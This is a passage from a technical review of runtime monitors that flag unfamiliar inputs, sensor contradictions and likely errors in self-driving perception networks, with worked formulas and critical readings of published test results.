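This method stores only two numbers per neuron, the lowest and highest activations seen in training. It would probably miss the damp road, because the activations may lie between those for dry and wet roads and so fall within every range. Storing separate ranges for each cluster reduces this problem. Ordinary images can also fall outside a range by chance. After 9,999 training images, a new image from the same source has a 2-in-10,000 chance of setting a new high or low for any given neuron. With 1,000 independent neurons, 18% of ordinary images would fall outside at least one neuron's range.

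All these methods require engineers to choose a layer. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed rule for choosing one, and the best layer and method vary between datasets.

### Scores computed from the output

The simplest monitors use only the class scores $z_k$ that a single network has already computed, whereas an ensemble needs the outputs of several. One option is to raise an alarm when the highest softmax probability is low, which means using

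$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

This fails when the network is confidently wrong. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so it discards their overall level. The energy score keeps the level:

$$s(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Class scores of 8, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 99.7% and an energy of −8.0. Scores of 3, −3 and −4 give the same probability but an energy of −3.0. If familiar objects usually produce high class scores, the higher energy in the second case indicates much weaker evidence for the same answer. Neither the probability nor the energy will flag an unfamiliar object that produces one high class score and low scores for the other classes.

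Output scores require almost no computation. Ferreira and colleagues note that these scores suit networks that classify images and seem better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than at detecting the networks' mistakes.

### From a score to a p-value

A reconstruction error of 5,000 means little on its own. Conformal anomaly detection converts it into a rank among the scores of familiar images. Cai and Koutsoukos adapted the method to driving in their 2020 paper, *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. Engineers split the familiar images into a training set, on which they train the scoring network, and a calibration set of $n$ images, whose scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ they store. For a new image with score $s_{\text{new}}$, the p-value is

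$$p = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\} + 1}{n + 1}$$

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as extreme as the new image's score, $p$ is $(4+1)/(999+1)$, or 0.005. The 1 added to the top and bottom of the fraction counts the new image itself. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the chance that it is among the five most extreme is 5 in 1,000. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever $p \le 0.005$ therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 0.5%.

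The formula in the 2020 paper leaves out the added ones and would give 4/999, or 0.004. The difference is tiny here, but without the added ones $p$ can be zero, which makes formulas that divide by it undefined.

The guarantee holds even if the score is bad. A monitor that scored each image with a random number would still have a false alarm rate of 0.5%, but it would miss 99.5% of unfamiliar inputs. The probability that a new image is familiar depends on how often unfamiliar images occur, so the p-value is not that probability.

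The calculation assumes exchangeability: the calibration images and the new images would have been equally likely to arrive in any other order. Video frames violate this because each closely resembles the one before, so the original order is far more likely than a shuffled one in which objects jump about. Strange scores therefore come in runs. If frames were independent, ten in a row with $p \le 0.005$ would have a probability of about $10^{-23}$, but at 20 frames per second an oddly painted lorry could cause such a run by staying in view for half a second.

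Cai and Koutsoukos shuffled their recorded frames before splitting them, which makes the training and calibration images exchangeable with each other but not with frames from a new drive. Shuffling can also put nearly identical frames, recorded a fraction of a second apart, in different sets. The calibration scores may then be too low, which would make ordinary frames from a new drive look unusual. Engineers can keep near-copies in the same set by assigning each drive entirely to one set, but they then need many more drives.

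### Adding up evidence over time

At 20 frames per second, a false alarm rate of 0.5% means one false alarm every ten seconds on average. Monitors can reduce this by waiting for several strange frames. The method in the 2020 paper combines $N$ p-values into one number:

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} b\,p_i^{\,b-1}\,db$$

The integral averages over all values of $b$, which avoids having to choose one, but the formula is easier to follow with a single value. With $b = 0.5$, each p-value multiplies the running product by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71 and a p-value of 0.005 by 7.1, so three p-values of 0.005 in a row multiply it by 354. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, each factor averages exactly 1, and the chance that the running product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

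Video frames don't meet that condition. To get round this, the autoencoder in the 2020 paper rebuilds each frame several times with random variations. The paper stated that the resulting p-values were independent and evenly spread, but Cai and Koutsoukos reversed that claim in 2022, noting that the rebuilt images all derive from one frame and don't come from the same distribution as the calibration images. A large $M$ is still a sign of unfamiliar input, but the 1% guarantee no longer applies, so engineers have to find a threshold by experiment.

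A running total called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") then combines evidence from successive frames:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + m_t - d)$$

Here $m_t$ is the logarithm of $M$ for frame $t$, and $d$ is an allowance that keeps the total near zero in ordinary driving. One setting in the experiments used $d = 6$ and an alarm threshold of 156. With that setting, a single very strange frame with $m_t = 100$ would add 94 to the total, which is too little to trigger the alarm, while consecutive, moderately strange frames with $m_t = 20$ would add 14 each and trigger it after 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds.

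Cai and Koutsoukos tested this autoencoder monitor and a second monitor in a simulator. The second monitor uses a network trained to map familiar images close to a single point, and scores each new image by its squared distance from that point. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h had to brake for a stationary car about 100 metres ahead. The training images contained only light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain gradually increased beyond 20. In one of these, the error in the estimated distance reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

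With the settings in the 2020 paper, both monitors detected all 92 cases of heavier rain, with at most two false alarms in the other 108 runs. The average delay ranged from 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1 second. These results are good, but the test was small. If each ordinary run lasted about seven seconds, as in the published example, the 108 runs total 13 minutes of driving. By the rule of three, a monitor with no false alarms in 13 minutes could still average one about every four minutes. The researchers also searched for settings that gave short delays, apparently on the same runs, so the monitors might perform less well on new ones.

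The autoencoder monitor could not keep up with incoming frames when it rebuilt each one 20 times, although the paper describes both monitors as fast enough for real time. It took about 75 milliseconds per frame, and frames arrived every 50 milliseconds. With ten rebuilds it took 37 milliseconds. The distance-based monitor took about 2 milliseconds.

In a separate test, the monitors detected all 105 simulated attacks in which black lines painted on the road were meant to divert a self-driving car. The familiar images came from only two conditions, clear noon and cloudy noon, and the researchers gave no false alarm rate for this test. The lines were also not designed to fool the monitors.

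The 2022 paper added real recordings from Ford vehicles. The researchers trained the monitors on a cloudy drive along motorways and bridges, then tested them on 20-second clips, half of them from a sunny residential area. The monitors raised no false alarms in 50 familiar clips and missed at most one of 50 unfamiliar ones, with an average delay of about 1.4 to 2.3 seconds. The weather and the type of road changed together, which made the shift large, so the result gives little idea of how the monitors would handle a small one.

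### What recent guarantees cover

Newer methods offer guarantees without requiring exchangeable frames. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) monitors the errors of a network that predicts where other road users will go. These errors normally switch between a low level in simple traffic and a high level in complex traffic, so an occasional burst of large errors does not indicate unfamiliar conditions. The monitor groups errors into blocks of 50, measures how much the pairs of successive errors in each block differ from those in the training data, and keeps a running total like the one above.

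Guo and Su prove that as the alarm threshold rises, the guaranteed average time between false alarms grows exponentially, while the upper limit on the average detection delay grows only linearly. If one threshold guarantees an average of 100 blocks before a false alarm, doubling it guarantees 10,000 and roughly doubles the limit on the delay. The proof assumes that the errors follow their switching model and that the shift is larger than a set allowance. In tests on three driving datasets, the method detected shifts 15–35% faster than earlier running-total methods at comparable false alarm rates. Guo and Su created those shifts by moving recorded paths about half a metre.

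The vehicle can compute a prediction error only after the other road user has moved. A pedestrian whom the perception network never detected has no predicted path and so no prediction error. The guarantees therefore cover a later stage than a monitor that checks images does.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* uses adaptive conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about where the data come from. At each step, the monitor predicts a range for how close the vehicle will come to breaking a safety rule. It then adjusts the error rate $q_t$ it aims for, depending on whether the true value fell outside the range ($e_t = 1$) or inside it ($e_t = 0$):

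$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma(q - e_t)$$

After an error, $q_t$ falls and the next range gets wider. Over $T$ steps, the average error rate differs from the target $q$ by at most $(\max(q_1, 1-q_1) + \gamma)/(T\gamma)$. With a target and starting value of 5% and $\gamma = 0.01$, this limit is $96/T$. At 20 predictions per second, it takes eight minutes to guarantee an average error rate within one percentage point of the target. Because the guarantee covers only the average, errors could still be frequent when a car enters a tunnel. Wider ranges also cause more false alarms, which the researchers try to reduce by updating the prediction model as conditions change.

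### Features from large pretrained models

All these methods depend on a good score, and a network trained on a modest driving dataset may learn features too crude to provide one. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) took features from four large vision models trained on huge and varied collections of images. They tested CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions; DINO and DINOv2, which were trained on pictures without labels; and Grounding DINO, which finds objects described in words.

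The pretrained model stays fixed and turns each image into a list of 512 to 1,536 numbers. The researchers ran the perception network's own training images through the model and described the resulting features in five ways. Two simply measure the angle between the new image's features and those of the training images, either one by one or through their average. Another draws a boundary around the training features. The remaining two estimate a density. A Gaussian mixture adds together $K$ bell-shaped clusters with weights $\pi_k$:

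$$\hat{p}(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

A normalizing flow learns a reversible function $g$ that reshapes the features into one standard bell curve, then corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $h$:

$$\hat{p}(h) = \mathcal{N}(g(h) \mid 0, I)\,\left|\det J_g(h)\right|$$

In most tests, the familiar images came from Cityscapes. The unfamiliar ones contained novel objects, changed conditions or both. The table shows miss rates at a false alarm rate of 5% for two of the pretrained models, each combined with a normalizing flow. The Grounding DINO column is for the larger of that model's two versions.

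| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards on the road (Lost and Found) | 16% | 37% |
| Objects inserted by a generative model | 2% | 43% |
| Thin synthetic fog | 36% | 67% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 21% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 47% |
| Synthetic raindrops on the lens | 0% | 4% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |
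| Obstacles and changed conditions together | 0% | 0% |
| Indian streets | 0% | 0% |

Large changes to the whole image were easy to detect. Thin fog was much harder to detect than dense fog. Real rain, recorded without drops on the lens, was harder to detect than synthetic drops. The perfect score on Indian streets may be partly due to different cameras as well as different streets.

The results for the inserted objects are harder to interpret, because the generative model may have left faint traces in the pixels that the monitor could have detected instead of the objects. Inserting ordinary cars in the same way would help to separate the two explanations. The choice of density model also mattered a great deal. With the same Grounding DINO features, the method that averages angles missed 83% of the inserted objects, compared with 2% for the flow. A team that picked the wrong combination would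 need examples of unfamiliar objects to discover that its monitor was almost useless.

Keser and colleagues compared their method with seven existing ones that use the internal layers or output of a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. They also tried the same design with features from networks trained on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of everyday photographs. The table gives some of the miss rates, again at a false alarm rate of 5%. GradNorm is a score based on the network's gradients, which measure how its output would change if its weights changed slightly.

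| Method | Real hazards | Inserted objects | Dense fog | Synthetic raindrops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Nearest neighbours | 78% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| GradNorm | 43% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| ImageNet features, Swin network | 44% | 53% | 35% | 5% |
| CLIP features, ResNet50 network | 52% | 57% | 53% | 16% |
| Grounding DINO features, Swin network | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

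The energy score did no better than chance. It was designed for networks that give one answer per image, whereas a small obstacle changes the output at only a few of a street scene's many pixels. GradNorm was excellent at detecting fog and raindrops but poor at detecting inserted objects.

The best combination tested by Keser and colleagues supports their conclusion that the large pretrained models clearly outperform the older methods. But it used a Swin network, which is larger than the ResNet50 used by all the older methods. When the large-model features also came from a ResNet50, GradNorm, one of the older methods, easily beat them on fog and raindrops. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet missed 25% of the foggy images, while CLIP missed 53%. Broad pretraining consistently helped with novel objects, but its benefit in bad weather depended on the model.

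### Whether broad pretraining replaces the vehicle's own data

A large pretrained model can represent a stroller even if the vehicle's training data contain none, which removes one weakness of monitors that learn everything from those data. However, its representation does not indicate whether the perception network was trained on strollers. Keser and colleagues therefore fit the density model to the perception network's training images, and engineers would have to refit it whenever they retrained the network on new data.

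In their tests with real weather, the images of fog, night, rain and snow came from ACDC, a different dataset from Cityscapes, so the researchers added ACDC's clear-weather images to the monitor's training data. Otherwise, the monitor might have flagged ACDC images only because they showed different roads.

Better features also don't stop a planted backdoor trigger from looking familiar. How familiar an input looks in the pretrained model's features may not reflect how well the perception network handles it, because the two networks learned different things. For example, a single training image of an overturned wheelchair might make similar images look fairly familiar to the monitor, even though the perception network learned almost nothing from it.

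Even the threshold may need extra data. The researchers describe the method as requiring no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but according to the longer version of the paper, they set the threshold with a few familiar and a few unfamiliar images. The published miss rates, however, use a threshold based only on familiar images. For Cityscapes, these are the 500 validation images, so the 25 strangest determine the threshold.

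Most of the tests concern weather and novel objects, and none includes an adversarial input. The four pretrained models are publicly available, so an attacker could calculate pixel changes that make the monitor rate an image as similar to the training data.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Critics object that all these scores measure how unusual an input is rather than whether the system is still safe. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* supports this with a standard control problem, in which a small network moves a cart left and right to balance a pole. The researchers changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. In many settings, the movements became very improbable compared with those in training, while the pole stayed well within its safe limits. A monitor based on likelihood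 would have raised alarms even though the controller was working. Changes in the pole's mass did little harm on average, but stronger gravity and certain pole lengths reduced performance.

In the painted-line test, the 2020 monitors flagged all 105 attacks, although only 69 caused a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos left open whether images alone are enough to distinguish the attacks that cause crashes from those that don't.

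The critics instead propose a monitor that predicts safety violations directly, using the vehicle's position, a map and the locations of obstacles, all of which they assume to be free of errors. On a real road, much of that information comes from the perception network. If the network has missed a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on its list of obstacles will predict a clear road.

A moving vehicle cannot measure danger directly, because it has no correct labels to show whether its perception network is wrong. It can measure how unfamiliar an input is without labels. Keser and colleagues tested how useful that substitute is by taking segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, running them on images of Indian streets, and keeping only the images that the monitor rated most familiar.

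| Images kept | Segmentation score (ResNet50) |
|---|---|
| All | 43.6% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% |

The score, the same overlap measure as for Cityscapes, rose steadily, and two other networks showed the same pattern. The monitor had never used the networks' outputs or the correct labels, so unfamiliarity itself helped to predict errors. But discarding three quarters of the images raised the score by less than six percentage points, and the networks still made many mistakes on the images that the monitor rated most familiar.

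## Monitors that look for contradictions and likely errors

Perception networks also make mistakes on images that resemble their training data. Some monitors therefore look for contradictions, such as a pedestrian whom only one sensor detects, rather than for unfamiliar images. Others learn from a network's past mistakes which patterns of internal activity tend to accompany an error.

### A pedestrian whom only the lidar detects

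Suppose a vehicle's lidar network detects a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, but its camera network detects nobody there. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, describe a monitor that looks for such conflicts without examining how the networks work. They applied it to Apollo, which produces four lists of obstacles: one each from the camera, lidar and radar, and one that merges the three. The monitor runs three tests on each pair of lists, 18 in all. The first test fails if the lists contain different numbers of obstacles in the area that both sensors cover. The second fails if two matched obstacles are at least 2.5 metres apart, and the third if they belong to different classes. Algorithms then use the results to identify which outputs are faulty, typically in less than five milliseconds.

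The missing pedestrian makes the counting test fail. Either at least one list is wrong or the test has raised a false alarm, perhaps because a post hides her from the camera but not from the lidar. If a list is wrong, the camera network may have missed a real person, or the lidar may have registered false points from fog, a mirror or a spoofing laser. If the camera network also reports a non-existent obstacle somewhere else, the totals match and the counting test passes. The position test would still fail if that obstacle is far enough from the pedestrian.

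When the lidar network reports a pedestrian and the camera network does not, the chance that the pedestrian is real depends on how often each network makes mistakes. As an invented example, suppose that a pedestrian is present in 1% of such scenes, that the lidar network detects 95% of pedestrians and reports a false one in 0.1% of empty scenes, and that the camera network misses 5% of pedestrians. A real pedestrian then causes this disagreement in $0.01 \times 0.95 \times 0.05$, or 0.048%, of scenes, and a false one in about 0.099%, so the chance that the pedestrian is real is 32%. If the camera network misses half of all pedestrians at night, the chance rises to 83%, although the networks' outputs are the same. Neither figure applies if somebody is aiming a spoofing laser at the car, because the 0.1% covers only accidental false detections.

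A third sensor can help identify the faulty one. If the radar also reports an obstacle at that position, the camera disagrees with two sensors that agree with each other. One algorithm that Antonante and colleagues propose looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the test results, which here is a single fault in the camera's list. If each test compares two outputs and always fails when exactly one of them is wrong, tests on $n$ outputs can identify at most $(n-1)/2$ faulty ones. Two outputs are therefore too few to identify any fault, three are enough for one, and identifying two faults takes at least five. Apollo's merged list counts as a fourth output, but it adds little independent evidence because it comes from the other three.

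These comparisons rely on the sensors failing independently. If the camera and lidar networks each miss 5% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same pedestrian 0.25% of the time, and the comparison shows no conflict. If fog raises each miss rate to 40%, both miss the same pedestrian 16% of the time if their misses are still independent, and 40% of the time if they always miss the same people. Even in clear weather, both networks can miss an object if neither has learned its class. An attacker who can reach both sensors can also make them agree on a false object, as happened with the matching phantoms in the KITTI recordings.

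Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, compare the camera and lidar object lists only inside a safety zone around the vehicle that changes with speed and steering angle. Comparing everything in view would produce many unimportant alarms, since cameras and lidars differ in how well they detect distant objects. They require at least two sources of sensor data to consistently detect every object in the zone. They tested the monitor on a model car in a laboratory and assessed it qualitatively, so the trial gives no error rates for real traffic.

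A monitor can also respond gradually to a disagreement. *RACF* (2026) compares a camera-based distance $d$ with a lidar distance $\ell$, after converting the lidar distance to the camera's scale, and computes a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w = \text{clip}\left(\frac{|d-\ell| - \tau_{\text{low}}}{\tau_{\text{high}} - \tau_{\text{low}}},\,0,\,1\right)^{\gamma}$$

The software keeps the camera's distance when $w$ is 0 and moves towards a corrected estimate as $w$ rises. With illustrative thresholds of 1 and 3 metres and $\gamma = 1$, a disagreement of 2 metres gives the two estimates equal weight. The relationship between the camera and lidar measurements was highly unstable, so the researchers did not simply replace the camera's distance with the lidar's.

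### Earlier frames and physical limits

Earlier frames can help identify which sensor is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from previous frames and the vehicle's own motion, then comparing each sensor's data with the prediction. If the camera data differ from the prediction much more than the radar data do, the camera is more likely to be wrong. The method works best just after a fault begins, because after several frames the prediction is also based on faulty data.

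Simpler temporal tests compare one list of obstacles with the next. Antonante and colleagues check, for example, that an obstacle doesn't disappear while it should still be in view. They first allow for its movement, assuming constant speed because successive detections are usually less than 30 milliseconds apart. Comparing successive lists would have revealed many inconsistencies in Tempe, where the label for the woman with the bicycle kept changing for several seconds before the crash.

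A monitor can check for physically impossible changes. If a pedestrian's position jumps three metres between frames a tenth of a second apart, her apparent speed is 108 km/h, so either at least one of the positions is wrong or the software has confused two people. Antonante and colleagues give a similar test for the vehicle's own estimated motion, which should not exceed what the vehicle can do.

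These tests rely on errors coming and going, or at least beginning abruptly. They can miss the constant error caused by a class missing from the training data, because a pedestrian whom the network never detects can't disappear from its list of objects. Replayed recordings and forged satellite navigation signals that drift slowly can also pass, because the movement they show is plausible.

*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) describes a more detailed physical check, which tests whether a vehicle reported by a network would produce the radar data actually received. From the network's estimate of the vehicle's position, size and heading, the software calculates which sides should face the radar, how strongly they should reflect, and what pattern of speeds the turning wheels should add. It then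 compares the expected and measured data using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values would have to move to match the other. If the network reports a car seen from behind but the radar points run along its side, the distance is large, and the software rotates the estimate to find a better match.

On 1,192 real radar frames, this improved heading accuracy by about 19% over the network alone. The check starts from a vehicle the network has already reported, so it can't find one the network missed. It also uses the same radar data as the network, so a physically convincing forgery could pass.

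### Edges as a sign of tampering

A monitor can look for contradictions using a single camera image. At the outline of a parked car in front of a distant wall, the image usually has an edge, the estimated distance changes suddenly, and a segmentation network should change its label from car to building. Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, used such matches to look for adversarial changes. They trained one network to produce both a depth map and a segmentation, extracted the edges from the image and both outputs, and measured how well each of the three pairs of edge maps matched. Their monitor raised an alarm if at least two pairs matched unusually badly.

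The table shows how often it did so for an attack called PGD, which refines its pixel changes in many small steps, and for random noise. Strength is the root-mean-square change in pixel values. The false alarm rate on unaltered images was 5%.

| Strength | KITTI, attack | KITTI, noise | Cityscapes, attack | Cityscapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 12% | 37% | 49% |
| 4 | 31% | 49% | 85% | 99% |
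| 8 | 71% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The monitor detected strong attacks well. But on KITTI it flagged the weakest attack in the table no more often than it flagged unaltered images, and the researchers found that PGD could badly mislead the network at strengths of 4 and below without triggering an alarm. Plain noise triggered the monitor at least as often as the attack did, so an alarm is not evidence that anyone has tampered with the image. The network and monitor ran at 20 frames per second, so a 5% false alarm rate means an average of one false alarm per second.

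Klingner and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the monitor and tried to keep the edges consistent. At strength 8 on KITTI, the detection rate was 77%, compared with 74% for the same attack when it didn't try to keep the edges consistent. They conclude that even an attacker with full knowledge cannot fool the monitor, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The monitor's segmentation edges depend on an abrupt choice between classes, so the attacker couldn't calculate the effect of small pixel changes directly and used a smooth approximation instead. A different approximation might evade the monitor better.

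The check assumes that an attack disturbs the image and the two outputs in different ways. All the tests changed the whole image, and the researchers expect weaker results for changes to a small area, such as a patch. A convincing obstacle projected onto the road might produce matching edges in the image and both outputs, because the network could treat it as a real object.

### When combining scores helps

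A vehicle with several monitors could combine their scores in the hope that one will detect what another misses. Szabó, Weltsch and Ádámné-Major (2026) tested this on camera and lidar data in *When Does Score Fusion Help?* They combined scores within each sensor and did not compare the two sensors. The camera test used about 215,000 computer-generated pictures of animals, in which the species and the surroundings could change separately.

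Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. One method of combining scores converted each score to a conformal p-value, its rank among the scores of familiar images, and combined the p-values with equal weight using Fisher's formula, $-2\sum_i \ln p_i$. The other measured how many standard deviations each score lay from its average on familiar images, then averaged the results.

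| Camera monitor | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance from one network | 0.906 |
| Best mix of p-values from that network | 0.725 |
| Mahalanobis distances from two networks, as p-values | 0.716 |
| The same two distances, standardised and averaged | 0.926 |
| The same, plus two other signals | 0.929 |

Combining p-values made the results worse because p-values here depend only on ranks, which discard how extreme a score is. With 1,800 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,801, and any distance beyond the calibration range gets that value, however large it is. A strong monitor's clearest evidence therefore counts no more than a weak monitor's occasional outlier. Standardised scores avoid this because they preserve how extreme each score is. The second network also helped because it was trained differently and so detected some changes in the surroundings that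 the first one missed. The final gain of 0.023 may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the best of about 34 combinations and trained the main network only once.

For lidar, the researchers used objects from nuScenes and treated classes such as animals and debris as unfamiliar. The best single score, based on softmax, reached 0.816. Combining it with nearest-neighbour distance gave 0.828, but the gain disappeared when the researchers kept the calibration data strictly separate. They also simulated a failing lidar by deleting 90% of each object's points. On this test, nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.725, while the softmax score reached only 0.520, barely better than guessing. Combining their p-values gave 0.680, so adding the softmax score made detection worse than using nearest-neighbour distance alone.

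Szabó and colleagues consider the limit on false alarms more useful than the combined scores. Suppose a monitor with a fixed threshold flags some share of $N$ familiar test inputs. The probability that its true false alarm rate exceeds that share by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2N}$ is at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 0.96 percentage points for 16,200 camera images and 0.25 for 241,346 lidar samples. Like the conformal guarantee, this limit holds even for a bad score, but it requires future familiar inputs to resemble the test inputs and does not cover misses.

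One of the published false alarm rates can't be right as described. The researchers report that their combined camera score flagged 3.2% of familiar images at a threshold that caught 95% of images with new surroundings. Any score that achieves this must have an AUROC of at least $0.95 \times 0.968$, or 0.92, but they report an AUROC of 0.68. The 3.2% may belong to a different threshold, in which case the monitor missed far more than 5% of the images with new surroundings.

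### Learning from a detector's past mistakes

Engineers can also train a monitor to predict errors directly. They run a trained detector on labelled images, mark each frame in which it missed an object, and train a small second network to predict which frames contain misses from the detector's internal activity. On the road, the second network needs no labels or extra sensors.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) applies this to a lidar detector on nuScenes. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the vehicle, which happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames. The monitor reduces each channel of the detector's activity to five numbers, such as its mean and maximum, and examines four frames covering 1.5 seconds. The paper compares it with a version that uses only the current frame and with two simpler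 scores.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarm rate when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 0.436 | 96% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.617 | 87% |
| Trained, one frame | 0.686 | 82% |
| Trained, four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

Detector confidence did worse than guessing. The researchers suspect this is because crowded frames contain both more objects to miss and more objects that the detector recognises easily. Using four frames helped, but the alarms still carry little information. At the setting in the last column, the best monitor would flag about 870 of the 918 errors but also nearly 3,900 frames without one, so an alarm would raise the chance of an error only from 15% to 18%. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as one source of evidence among several.

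*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) predicts missed vehicles and people in camera images. Earlier monitors mostly used the detector's last internal layer, but *LFA* takes features from four layers and learns how to weight them. The researchers tested it with two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger and more varied driving dataset. The miss rate here is the share of detector-error frames that the monitor failed to flag.

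| Detector and dataset | AUROC, confidence only | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LFA | Miss rate, last layer | Miss rate, LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 | 6% | 21% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 | 20% | 20% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 33% | 13% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 | 4% | 3% |

*LFA* had the highest AUROC in every case, sometimes by very little. However, its miss rate for DETR on KITTI was more than three times that of the last-layer monitor. A different threshold could lower the miss rate but would cause more false alarms. The miss rate in the last row is only 3%, but the AUROC of 0.716 means that the monitor must have flagged at least 26% of the frames that had no error. The learned weights were largest for the second layer on KITTI and the third on BDD100K, which suggests that a monitor trained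 on one dataset may not suit another.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the internal features of the detector YOLOv8 with those of DINO, one of the large vision models mentioned earlier. The monitor converts each set of features into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small for images in which the detector found every person and large for images in which it missed someone. The monitor rejects images with a large angle.

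The test used everyday photographs from COCO, not driving scenes. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. With the new monitor set to a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Monitors based on unfamiliarity raised the figure to at most 65.5%, and their AUROC for predicting missed people was only 0.53 to 0.54, against 0.93 for the new monitor. The comparison favours the new monitor because the others were not trained on examples of errors, but it does show that unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of mistakes on ordinary images. Some of the improvement may come from rejecting images of crowds, where the detector is more likely to miss at least one person.

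The researchers then kept the same threshold for unusual images, including drawings, tattoos and bad weather. With the monitor, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in accepted images, compared with 29.1% without a monitor and 32.8% with nearest-neighbour distance. In bad weather, the monitor raised the figure from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion says the method achieves 85% on both familiar and new kinds of image, but its results contradict this. The AUROC fell less sharply, to 0.80, so the monitor still ranked the images fairly well, but a threshold chosen on ordinary photographs let through too many bad ones.

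Monitors of this kind work only if future errors resemble those in their training data. Distributional shift makes that less likely, and a class missing from the labels can rule it out. *TRIM*, for instance, counts misses in eight categories of road user, which do not include strollers. If the detector overlooks a stroller but finds everything else, the frame goes into the training data as an example of correct detection. DINO may have learned about strollers elsewhere, but the second network still learns from labels that omit them. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that an attacker could evade their monitor with pixel changes that fool both YOLOv8 and DINO.

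## What tests show monitors detect and miss

In 2021, Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors on 79 sets of images that covered novel classes, distributional shift, noise, severe sensor failures and adversarial attacks. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than guessing. Later monitors have done much better on some of these problems, but their results still depend heavily on the cause of the unknown input, the monitor's threshold and what the researchers count as a success.

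### Three monitors and 79 test sets

Each monitor in the 2021 benchmark observed a different stage of an image classifier. ALOOC used the reconstruction error of the input image, Outside-the-Box used the ranges of activations inside the network, and ODIN rescaled the network's outputs and flagged images for which the resulting confidence was low. The classifier was a small network with about 100,000 weights. The researchers trained it on German traffic signs for some tests and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday subjects, for others.

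Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ counts the unfamiliar images flagged, $TN$ the familiar images accepted, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the misses. A perfect monitor scores 1, one that guesses scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. Accuracy can mislead when the two groups of images differ in size. If 80% of the test images are unfamiliar, a monitor that flags everything is right 80% of the time, but its MCC is 0 by convention.

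The table gives some of the scores for the network trained on German signs. The snow and fog are synthetic, at the heaviest of five settings. The attack is FGSM, which changes all the pixels slightly in one calculated step.

| Unfamiliar images | ALOOC (input) | Outside-the-Box (internal) | ODIN (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian traffic signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Everyday objects | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
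| Heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM attack | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |

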